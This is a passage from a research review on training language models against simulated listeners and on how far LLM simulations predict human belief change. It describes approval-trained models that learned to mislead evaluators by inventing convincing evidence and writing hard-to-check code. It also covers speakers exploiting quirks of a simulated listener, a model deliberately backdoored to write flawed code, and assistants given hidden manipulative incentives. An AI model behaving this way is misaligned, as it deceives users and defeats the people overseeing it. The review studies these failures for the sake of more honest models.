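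Duan and colleagues then fitted a new value for each expression to predict whether the model's answers were right. The fitting uses the same log score as Band and colleagues' reward, but it adjusts the dictionary and leaves the speaker unchanged. To keep rare expressions from getting erratic values, the method pulls expressions with similar meanings towards similar numbers. Duan and colleagues found that models often use words like "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people do, so readers would doubt such answers more than they should.

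A developer can use the new dictionary to decide which answers to check, but users still read the words in the ordinary way, so the speaker's wording would have to change to suit them. Yeh, Dong and Yu (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite the finished answer so that its hedges match a calibrated confidence estimate. They treat a hedge as a spread of probabilities that different readers might perceive, which keeps the disagreement that an average would discard, and measure how surprised those readers would be on learning the truth. Across three sets of questions and five families of models, the largest improvement in calibration was 58%, on the kind of questions the rewriting was tuned on.

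Other successors leave the listener out, like most of the methods that followed LACIE. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues that applies a proper scoring rule to the confidence a model states with its answer. *LoVeC* (2025) extends this kind of training to long answers, where the model writes a confidence score beside each factual statement. This covers all the claims in a paragraph, whereas Band and colleagues' reward covers one. But LoVeC's reward doesn't depend on whether readers use the scores.

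## What a speaker learns when a listener's reaction is its reward

LACIE and the method from Band and colleagues both use the correct answer to compute the reward. Wen and colleagues studied what happens when the reward depends only on whether people would approve of an answer.

They used the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A developer collects people's judgements of a model's outputs, trains a *reward model* to predict those judgements, and then trains the speaker to get high scores from the reward model. Training does not penalize the speaker for errors that the judges overlook.

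### Training on approval

In the reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried rewards from two reward models, one that imitated evaluators' verdicts on such arguments and one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users enter prompts and compare two models' replies.

In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote solutions to APPS problems. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on how evaluators worked. Evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude simulated listener's verdicts correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators.

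The human test covered 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether the speaker had produced an answer before or after training. The researchers counted an answer as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident in it. The false positive rate in the table is what earlier sections called overreliance, measured on questions the speaker got wrong both before and after training.

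| | Reading, evaluators' verdicts | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so the extra approval must have gone mostly to wrong answers. An evaluator errs by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. If the share of right answers stays the same, the change in approval plus the change in the error rate is therefore twice the change in the share of answers that are wrong but approved. In programming, that share rose by about 14 points, which accounts for the whole rise in approval. With the reward from evaluators' verdicts, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved right answers fell by about 5, so evaluators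 became worse at recognising both.

Carelessness does not explain the results. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained speaker's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, although the result for the ten programmers only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049). The readers may also have been harder to fool than ordinary users, because Wen and colleagues had dropped ten of the initial 45 after a training round, mainly for low accuracy and for agreeing blindly with the model.

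After training, the speaker invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The untrained speaker's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

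The evaluators' confidence ratings are less reliable than their verdicts. At 100% confidence, programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one, while answering "unsure" earned $2. A programmer with no idea would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, instead of $2. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as probabilities, so the study is better evidence of whether evaluators accepted an answer than of how strongly they believed it.

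These results come from small 2023 models and evaluators who were short of time. Abdulhai and colleagues give a broader but weaker test, comparing two Llama 3.1 models with their instruction-tuned versions in four conversation tasks. They write that the tuned versions were often more deceptive in the two strategic tasks, selling a house and bargaining over items, but their table shows this only for the house. There, belief misalignment (how far the speaker moves the listener's beliefs from the truth) rose from 0.37 to 0.49 for the smaller model and from 0.20 to 0.67 for the larger. In the other three tasks, tuning lowered the score in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the sixth. Instruction tuning involves more than training on approval, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the untuned models may have been unable to engage fully in the selling task. Still, the results count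 against the claim that such training makes models more misleading in every setting.

### Belief, correctness and accurate belief

Wen and colleagues also trained speakers directly on correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than under the approval rewards. But on the reading task the speaker had no incentive to explain itself well, and its unconvincing arguments often left readers unsure, so a speaker can learn to answer correctly without informing its listeners.

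A small calculation shows how the three rewards differ. Suppose a speaker is right 60% of the time, cannot tell which of its answers are right, and can set the listener's confidence through its wording.

| Listener's confidence in each answer | Reward for belief | Reward for correctness | Reward for accurate belief (negative Brier loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
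| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

Rewarding belief favours sounding certain, and rewarding correctness makes the wording irrelevant. Only the reward for accurate belief favours the wording that conveys the true 0.6. Rewarding human approval falls between rewarding belief and rewarding correctness, because evaluators try to reject errors. The more errors they can find in the time they have, the closer it comes to rewarding correctness.

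### Training on belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the seller in their house-showing task. The seller's reward was higher the closer the buyer's beliefs, as estimated by a language model, had moved to the truth. They trained on about 9,700 conversation pairs and held out another 2,400 for testing. The table also includes sellers trained with other methods, including KTO, which learns from examples labelled good or bad, and REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO.

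| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Model before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task success and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO lowered belief misalignment from the instruction-tuned model's 0.49 to 0.11, which Abdulhai and colleagues report as a 77.6% reduction. That percentage means little because zero on their rescaled scores marks the most informative conversations, not the absence of an effect. If the rescaling was linear, the raw scores fell from about −0.27 to −0.84. Both sellers would then have left the buyer better informed, but the trained one much more so.

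The text describes this gain as coming "without significant sacrifice" to the task, but task reward fell by a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. The seller that KTO trained only for task success also fell to 0.40, so the reinforcement methods may have hurt the seller's performance regardless of what they rewarded. Supervised training on filtered conversations halved the misalignment score and left task reward almost unchanged at 0.52, which may be the better result for a developer who cares about both measures.

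The larger problem is that the same kind of listener supplied both the reward and the test. Abdulhai and colleagues report no test of the trained sellers on people. The seller might have learned to be candid, or it might have learned only what shifts this particular model's estimates. Since that model apparently saw the true features, even a vague reply might have been enough to shift its estimates. Abdulhai and colleagues also describe the house's true features as fixed when they generated conversations, though one of their printed examples has a different house. If every training conversation concerned the same house, a seller could have scored well by memorising five facts.

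### The same assistant, trained on different simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested trained assistants on people. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, varying only the simulated user each copy talked to. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter language model prompted to role-play a person with a given goal. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on the user's side of about 270,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. The reward was the average of two language-model judges' scores for the whole conversation. The simulated user determined what the assistant had to respond to, but did not set the score.

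In the human test, 283 people on Prolific worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. On each of at least five turns, they saw two assistants' replies side by side and picked the better one. The assistant trained on the role-playing user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained on the role-playing user.

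This difference appeared in the judges' scores when the assistants talked to a fine-tuned user, but not when they talked to the role-playing user. The table gives each assistant's gain over the untrained assistant on a 100-point scale.

| Simulated user in the test | Gain after training on the role-playing user | Gain after training on the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | +20.0 | +20.2 |
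| Fine-tuned user | +12.0 | +21.6 |
| Second fine-tuned user, absent from all training | +11.9 | +21.7 |

People found no improvement in one of the assistants, but someone who tested only with the role-playing user would have concluded that both had improved equally.

Suh and colleagues measured preference, not whether people's beliefs were accurate. On a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user gained most in clarity, detail and neutrality, with no significant change in numerical accuracy or code correctness. Wen and colleagues also found that preference rose without a rise in accuracy, so the 58.1% doesn't measure whether users would be better informed. The experiment does show that the choice of simulated partner can determine whether training has any effect on people.

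### Wording that moves only the simulation

A speaker trained long enough against an imperfect measure will tend to find outputs that score higher without improving what the measure is meant to track. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and it can still happen when the reward takes the truth into account.

Suppose a speaker answers 60% of its questions correctly and can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Before training, it words all its answers alike, and both people and the simulated listener give each answer a 0.6 probability of being right, for an average Brier loss of 0.24. The simulated listener gives 0.9 to answers ending "as is well known" and 0.3 to answers ending "as is widely reported", while people give 0.7 to both. During training, the speaker learns to attach the first phrase to its right answers and the second to its wrong ones. The simulated listener's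 loss drops to 0.042, while people's loss rises to 0.25.

The reward in this example is a proper score, and the speaker honestly conveys what it knows, but in a code that only the simulated listener can understand.

Conversation gives a speaker another way to exploit a simulated user, because the speaker's replies affect how realistically that user behaves. A simulator trained on real conversations is reliable on similar ones, but Suh and colleagues point out that an assistant in training may steer towards unfamiliar exchanges, where the simulated user behaves unrealistically and the assistant can gain reward from the errors. Their own simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, so they added a rule that discarded such replies and sampled again.

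### What the safeguards can do

A penalty for drift, like the one Band and colleagues used, lowers the speaker's reward as it moves away from the original model. It limits the size of the change but does not distinguish honest changes from exploits. In the example, the code gains about 0.47 points per answer under the log score. If the original model ended 10% of its answers with each phrase, using one of them every time incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23 points at Band and colleagues' setting, so the code still increases the reward. Tripling the penalty would prevent this, but it would also keep the speaker from learning to write "90% sure" and "30% sure", which people can understand. RLHF normally includes a penalty of this kind too, and Wen and colleagues' speaker, trained by common RLHF practice, still learned to mislead.

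Testing on a held-out listener, one that played no part in training, has better support. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the held-out simulated user ranked the two trained assistants in the same order as people did. But it also scored the role-play-trained assistant 11.9 points above the untrained one, and people didn't prefer that assistant to the untrained one. The human and simulated tests used different tasks and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a held-out simulation seems safer for choosing between speakers than for deciding whether one has improved. The held-out listener also has to differ from the training listener in the right way, since another role-playing user, with invented personas, put the role-play-trained assistant 16.7 points above the untrained one.

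Training against a mixture of listeners should help for a similar reason, since an exploit that works on one listener earns less when others ignore it, but the evidence is mixed. Suh and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Coste and colleagues, which found that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation. They also tried giving the role-playing user a random persona, such as an impatient one, but this made no detectable difference. The resulting assistant won 51.0% of automated comparisons against one trained without the personas. Prompted personas all come from one underlying model and probably share its quirks. Starting conversations with real users' opening messages helped more, and fine-tuning on real users helped most. A larger role-playing model did not help significantly, but a larger fine-tuned one did.

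Suh and colleagues propose two further safeguards that they did not test. Developers could start short simulated exchanges from points in real conversations, so that errors have less time to build up, or retrain the simulator on new conversations with the updated assistant. With short exchanges, though, an assistant would get little credit for a clarifying question that helps several turns later.

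Wen and colleagues tried to detect the speaker's wrong programs from its internal activations, using a small classifier called a *probe*. They tuned the probe on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The probe detected that model's wrong programs well, but it did little better than guessing on the approval-trained speaker.

That leaves tests on people after training, which have to measure accuracy. A developer who had asked Wen and colleagues' evaluators only whether they approved would have recorded a success in all three setups. The harm appeared in the false positive rates, which required an answer key to compute. Wen and colleagues note that a developer's own spot checks are no substitute, because the same arguments can convince developers too.

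### Premise 4

Simulated listeners do not always match the intended users once developers train a speaker against them, so premise 4 of the argument for substitution is false as a general claim. The role-playing user scored the assistant trained against it the same as one that people clearly preferred. Even the weaker version of the premise, which requires only that simulated listeners rank speakers correctly, failed there.

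The premise may hold for a particular listener and a limited amount of training. The best evidence that a reward for accurate belief carries over to people is still LACIE's drop in accepted errors, measured with five annotators whom the researchers had screened for attention to tone. Band and colleagues' annotators reported what a text stated, not what they believed. Abdulhai and colleagues' trained sellers have the largest reported gain, but it has not been tested with people. A developer can reasonably use simulated listeners during training, where people would be too slow, but to claim that the finished speaker misleads people less, the developer needs evidence from people who had no part in building the simulation.

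## Do simulated listeners change their beliefs as people do?

Even if no speaker trains against it, a simulated listener is useful only if it responds to answers as people would. Several studies from 2026 tested this by giving people and models the same texts and comparing the resulting beliefs. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because they measured different kinds of agreement between people and models.

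### Four grades of fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulated listener's beliefs match those of the people it stands for. It has at least four grades:

1. **Same average shift.** Simulated listeners' beliefs move as far as people's on average.
2. **Same distribution.** The simulated beliefs are also spread out as people's are, with as many firm believers and as many undecided.
3. **Same individual shifts.** Each simulated listener moves as far as the particular person it stands for.
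4. **Same ranking.** The answers that mislead people most also get the highest misleadingness scores from the simulated listeners.

Suppose a claim is false, and three answers each go to a different group of listeners, all of whom start at 0.5.

| Answer | People's belief afterwards | Simulated belief afterwards | People's misleadingness score | Simulated misleadingness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
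| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.24 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.24 |

The average shift is +0.10 for both people and simulated listeners. If the groups are equally large, the overall distribution of beliefs is also identical. But a developer using the simulation to pick the least misleading answer would pick A, which misleads people most. If the simulated listeners had instead moved to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their average shift would have been twice as large as people's, but the developer would have correctly picked C. A simulation therefore has to rank answers correctly if it is used to compare them, and has to get the average shift right if it is used to support a claim such as "this answer raises belief by ten points".

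A simulation that matched every individual exactly would have all four grades, but no simulation does, so the kind of error matters. The error in a simulated listener's shift can be split into three parts:

simulated shift = person's shift + *b* + *c* + *e*

Here *b* is an error common to all answers, *c* depends on the answer, and *e* varies from listener to listener. Averaging over many listeners removes *e*. Because *b* changes every answer's average shift by the same amount, it doesn't affect the order of answers by average shift, though it can still distort scores when some of the propositions are true and others false. Only *c* can change which answer appears to move people most, and adding listeners does not remove it. A simulation can therefore rank answers well even if it is often wrong about individuals, or badly even if it is nearly right about them.

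### Realistic responses, wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated responses. They used an experiment that had tested 11 messages and exercises about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received each participant's profile and predicted their belief, support for climate policies and action on a scale of 0 to 100.

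The models' predictions of individual responses were off by 24 to 26 points on average, close to the 23 to 24 points for ordinary regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

Li and Ji then chose prompts as a developer might, by how well the simulated responses matched those of people who had seen no message. Showing the models examples from similar respondents gave the best match but made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error in Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of effects on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason through a theory of how values and beliefs lead to action improved the effect estimates in eight of the nine combinations, but choosing prompts by this match would not have consistently led to that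 prompt.

These models are well behind the current ones, but the two kinds of accuracy were also only weakly related in two further experiments with 20,785 people. So a developer who adjusts a simulated listener until its beliefs resemble people's beliefs may make it worse at measuring how an answer changes those beliefs.

### Average and individual shifts

For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 391 people in the UK, who rated statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For each topic, participants then read three Reddit comments and rated the statement again. Six models simulated each participant, predicting the second rating from the participant's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details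 and personality scores, along with the same three comments.

This gave 1,173 pairs of ratings for each model. The last column of the table shows how closely the model's ranking of the three comments by convincingness matched the participant's, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | Average size of error | Rank correlation for comments |
|---|---|---|---|
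| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

Only Llama had a significant directional bias after correction for six tests. The other five models got the average right to within a tenth of a point. But GPT-5-Mini had the second-largest individual errors despite having the smallest bias, because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Some errors also cancelled across topics and sets of comments, so Pohl and colleagues found differences between people and models in separate analyses that disappeared in the total. Such errors depend on what the listener read, so they can change a ranking.

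People often kept their first rating, but those who changed it tended to move a long way. The models changed their ratings more often but by smaller amounts, and most models placed too many people at the neutral midpoint.

This difference can reverse a ranking even when the simulation gets the average shifts right. Suppose ten people start at 0.5 on a false claim. Answer A fully convinces two of them and doesn't change the other eight, for an average misleadingness score of +0.15. Answer B moves all ten to 0.62, for a score of +0.13, so A ranks as more misleading. A simulation that spreads A's effect evenly puts all ten listeners at 0.60. This keeps the average shift correct but lowers A's score to +0.11, so B now ranks as more misleading.

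*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduced PUPPET, a dataset of conversations with 1,035 participants in the United States and the UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again. In four of the six versions of the experiment, the assistant had a hidden incentive, either harmful (such as commercial gain for the system's owner) or meant to benefit the user.

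Four models read each transcript and the participant's first rating, then predicted the second rating. Their predicted shifts correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance. But as estimates of one person's belief, the predictions were hardly better than assuming that the conversation had no effect. People's ratings moved up or down by almost 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of almost 16. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3, and the other three models' errors were between 15.6 and 16.6. The models also had the advantage of reading the person's replies, which a simulated listener has to invent.

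Judges that rate the text did much worse. Shen and colleagues applied four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or deception to the same conversations. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief shift (−0.05 to 0.04), and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. The frameworks may still recognise manipulative wording. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, similar scores agreed fairly well with annotators' ratings, so a score can match people's opinion of a conversation without predicting how much the conversation changes beliefs.

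One of the four predictors, Llama 3.1 70B, also made errors that depended on the assistant's goal, overestimating belief shifts when the hidden incentive was harmful. Using it to compare assistants would exaggerate the difference between harmful and benign ones. The other three models were about equally accurate in all six versions of the experiment.

### Where the listener starts

In the study by Pohl and colleagues, the models' averages were good only when the models were given each person's first rating. When they had to predict that rating from the person's profile, all six produced too few strong opinions. Their predictions of the second rating, based on these predicted first ratings, were significantly biased for every model.

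Personas did little to make simulated listeners more accurate. Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic and personality details from three models' prompts and found no consistent change in accuracy. This makes sense, because those details hardly predicted how people's ratings changed either. In the PUPPET study, adding a person's profile clearly improved the predictions of only one of four models.

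A wrong starting belief can change the sign of a misleadingness score. Suppose a claim is true and a listener ends at 0.5. If the listener started at 0.3, the score is −0.24, so the answer informed them. If they started at 0.7, the score is +0.16, so it misled them. When a developer compares two answers for the same listeners, the prior loss is the same for both and cancels out, but the starting belief still affects where each answer leaves the listener.

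A practical solution is to ask real people only for their starting beliefs, which takes one question per proposition, and have models simulate how those beliefs change. This is harder in a long exchange, because each round starts from the beliefs the last one produced. Pohl and colleagues warn that the simulated beliefs may then move further from those of real people with each round, a risk they call *simulation drift*.

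### Which arguments persuade

The rank correlations in the table are all close to zero, so the models could not predict which comments a given person would find convincing. Part of the reason is that people disagreed with one another. Each comment's average rank among people was near the middle, so even a perfect prediction of the average ranking would have matched individual rankings poorly. The models, by contrast, ranked the same comments highly whichever person they were simulating. Such a simulated panel would show clear differences between comments that people, on average, find about equally convincing.

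In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took their human data from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where Pohl and colleagues also collected comments. Users post an opinion, invite objections, and publicly mark any reply that changed their view. The researchers formed 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

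The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. The rates below for two of the models are calculated from the published error shares.

| Model | Accepted replies that had persuaded the poster | Accepted replies that had not | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 0.31 |
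| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 0.32 |

The two models were about equally poor at distinguishing the replies (their d′ values were almost the same), but one accepted them much more readily than the other. The prompt affected acceptance just as much. Gemini accepted 80% of replies when it played the poster, but 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an observer. A simulated acceptance rate may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the answers.

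The models also responded to different features of the text than people did. People were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post, while models preferred replies that stayed close to it. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 42% of posters and, on average, 24% of models, though there were only about 60 such replies. If two answers differ in one of these features, simulated listeners may rank them in the wrong order, even if a developer uses many listeners.

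Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. A poster who did not mark a reply may have changed their mind later in the discussion, or may never have read the reply. But the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, which noise in the human labels alone would not produce. Replacing one model with another, or averaging several, would not remove the errors they share.

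### Human-likeness as a score

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a simulated listener that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs. Their system, PersuasionTrace, first collected human data by having GPT-5 argue with people about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid" and asking for their belief after each message. In one analysis, about half of the people barely changed their beliefs, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted.

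The new listener is a *Bayesian network*, a small graph that links belief in the proposition to three or four related beliefs. A language model splits each message into claims and estimates which beliefs each claim supports and how strongly. A fixed rule raises or lowers the probabilities, giving more weight to the style of argument that this listener responds to. A language model then writes the listener's reply. Moore and colleagues compared this listener with two prompted models, one of which also received a description of the graph.

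| Listener | Human-likeness (0–100) | Error in replaying real people | Rank of bare repetition among six persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0 | 0.151 | Not tested |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.143 | 6th |
| Prompted model | 64.7 | 0.145 | 2nd |
| Prompted model with graph description | 64.2 | 0.145 | 1st |

GPT-5.4 assigned the human-likeness scores after reading 50 conversations from each group, along with the listener's reported beliefs. The network scored about the same as people and far above the prompted models. But these scores show only how human-like GPT-5.4 rates the conversations, and a listener could score well while changing its mind about different things than a person would.

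The replay test is closer to what is needed for a misleadingness score. It used 76 people who discussed a single proposition and had also rated the related beliefs. Each simulated listener started from a real person's beliefs, and the researchers measured how far its final beliefs were from those of other people who had started with similar beliefs. The three simulations were almost equally accurate, so this test hardly distinguishes the one that looks human from the two that do not. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal. All three simulations came closer than another real person did, probably because a typical response is a better prediction than one individual's.

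Moore and colleagues had the same three listeners talk to six persuaders, and the listeners differed on which was most persuasive. Five persuaders were recent language models, and the sixth only repeated that the proposition was true or false. One prompted listener ranked the repetition first, and the other ranked it second. In one case, a prompted listener started with a belief of 0.03 that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03, but repetition raised it to 0.92. The network ranked repetition last, which is surely more plausible. However, there is no human ranking to compare it with, because only GPT-5 argued with people in the study.

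The prompted listeners also moved more easily in one direction. One of them started out almost certain that people convicted of serious crimes should not regain the right to vote, and a persuader raised its belief that they should to 0.93. When it started out almost certain that they should, a persuader could not move it at all. On average, the gap between arguing for and against a proposition was 0.15 for the prompted model, 0.24 for the one with the graph description and 0.08 for the network. A developer who tested an assistant on one of the prompted listeners would find the assistant more persuasive when it argued for a position the listener's model already leaned towards.

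### Who believes false claims

Other researchers have studied who believes a false claim, rather than how an answer changes people's beliefs. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used surveys of 486 Americans on health, 377 Americans on climate change and 708 South Koreans on the politics of the pandemic. Participants rated false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and said how willing they were to share them. Models answered the same questions after reading each participant's profile.

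The simulated answers had broadly similar overall distributions to people's and correlated moderately with them, but the relationships between the answers were much less realistic. Personal characteristics explained 4% to 23% of the variation in people's answers but 58% to 87% in the simulated ones. The simulated answers depended heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and hardly at all on whom a person talks to, although both mattered for people. Some of this exaggeration arises because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all the models, which removes random variation. Still, a simulated panel of this kind would probably overstate how much two groups of users differ in their susceptibility to the same answer.

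The simulations also linked belief too closely to action. The rank correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was 0.34 to 0.61 for people and 0.74 to 0.96 for the simulations. Li and Ji found the same pattern for climate change, where the correlation between belief and action was 0.11 for people and 0.39 to 0.75 for one model, depending on the prompt. This is a problem for using simulated acceptance rates to measure overreliance. People sometimes act on answers they doubt, for instance because checking takes time, or ignore answers they believe, and a simulated listener may do so much less often.

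### Cases of agreement

Some simulations have predicted human results well. *BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether particular people would judge a claim true or false, using datasets with 318 and 409 participants. The models were given two of the person's other judgements, typical beliefs for the person's demographic group from a large survey, or both. The highest accuracy was 92%, which supports the finding that starting beliefs matter more than demographic labels. But that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people give the most common answer. If nearly everyone recognises a headline as fake, a model that also recognises it can predict nearly everyone's judgement without simulating individual people.

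The best evidence that models can predict effects comes from a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, which *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes as the largest test of its kind. GPT-4's predictions for survey experiments on representative panels of Americans correlated at 0.85 with the actual average effects. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as human forecasts. The correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups.

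This may be compatible with the poor rankings above, because experiments on different subjects may be easier to tell apart than two answers to one question. Suppose each prediction equals the true effect plus a random error, and the correlation across experiments is 0.85. If the true effects vary only a third as much across answers as across experiments, while the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.47. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) makes a related argument that when simulations are used only to rank interventions, the rankings are coarser than they look, and only comparison with human data can show by how much. A later section covers how a small human sample can correct simulated scores once their correlation with human scores is known.

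Simulated and human listeners also gave similar overall results for the speakers that Band and colleagues and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained to convey confidence. In those studies, listeners mostly had to interpret a stated probability or the speaker's tone, and the researchers kept prior knowledge out of the human tests as far as they could. A listener can read off "75%" without having a realistic starting belief or weighing an argument.

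Larger models may close part of the gap. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 models and found that predictions of survey answers and behaviour in psychology experiments improved steadily with the amount of computation used in training. Predictions of some human biases, including risk aversion, did not improve, even after fine-tuning. None of the tasks tested whether models change their beliefs as people do after reading a text. Among further models that Pohl and colleagues tested, larger ones generally made smaller individual errors, but size was not related to whether a model was biased in one direction. Larger models may therefore make better individual predictions but still make the errors that affect rankings.

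### From opinions to facts

Most of these tests used opinions, such as whether penalty shootouts are a good way to settle a match. Opinions like this have no correct answer, so the researchers could measure how far beliefs moved but not whether they moved towards the truth. The results therefore apply only indirectly to misleadingness scores.

Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect similar problems with facts. They sorted the original posts into claims of fact (28%), value and policy, and the models' agreement with people was about equally poor for all three. But a claim of fact on this forum is usually a disputed generalisation that the poster has argued for at length. A question about a drug's side effects or the date of a battle is different, because the model may have learned the answer in training.

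As an earlier section showed, a simulated listener that already knows the truth barely changes its belief after an answer that misleads people. The size of this error varies between answers, so it can change how assistants rank. If two assistants each persuade people of one false claim, and the simulated listener knows the truth only about the first claim, the first assistant will look harmless even though it misled people just as much as the second. An assistant that makes mistakes about well-known facts will also look less misleading than it is, because a model is most likely to know those facts. A model's existing leanings can cause a similar distortion for opinions, but on factual questions its existing beliefs usually favour the truth, so the simulation will tend to underestimate how misleading false answers are.

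The study of science news by Soós and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of factual texts. Their final simulated reader got the students' overall distribution of answers right but poorly predicted which texts taught people most.

A proper test would randomly assign people to different answers to the same factual questions, record their beliefs before and after, and compare each answer's average misleadingness score among people with its simulated score. It would also need enough people per answer, because chance variation in the human averages limits how closely any simulation can match them. Suppose the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and individual people's scores vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even a perfect simulation would then correlate with the human averages at only about 0.71 with 25 people per answer, and about 0.89 with 100.

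## Simulated users in conversation

Researchers can compare people and simulated listeners on the same text, but a conversation has no fixed text because the user helps write it. Users decide what to ask and which facts to mention. They misread replies, object to some, and stop when they think they have heard enough. Any of this can change what the assistant says next, and so what the user believes at the end. A simulated user therefore has to match people in how it behaves as well as in how its beliefs change.

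### The question that exposes an omission

The used car needs a costly repair, but the trusting buyer's belief that it does fell from 0.40 to 0.15 on hearing only that the car had passed its inspection. A real buyer might then thank the assistant and leave. A simulated buyer might instead ask about known faults, and when the assistant mentioned the gearbox, the belief would rise to 0.90.

| Buyer | Final belief | Final loss | Misleadingness score |
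|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first reply | 0.15 | 0.7225 | +0.3625 |
| Asks about faults | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.35 |

Both buyers would react identically to any given message, so a test with fixed texts would find the simulation perfect.

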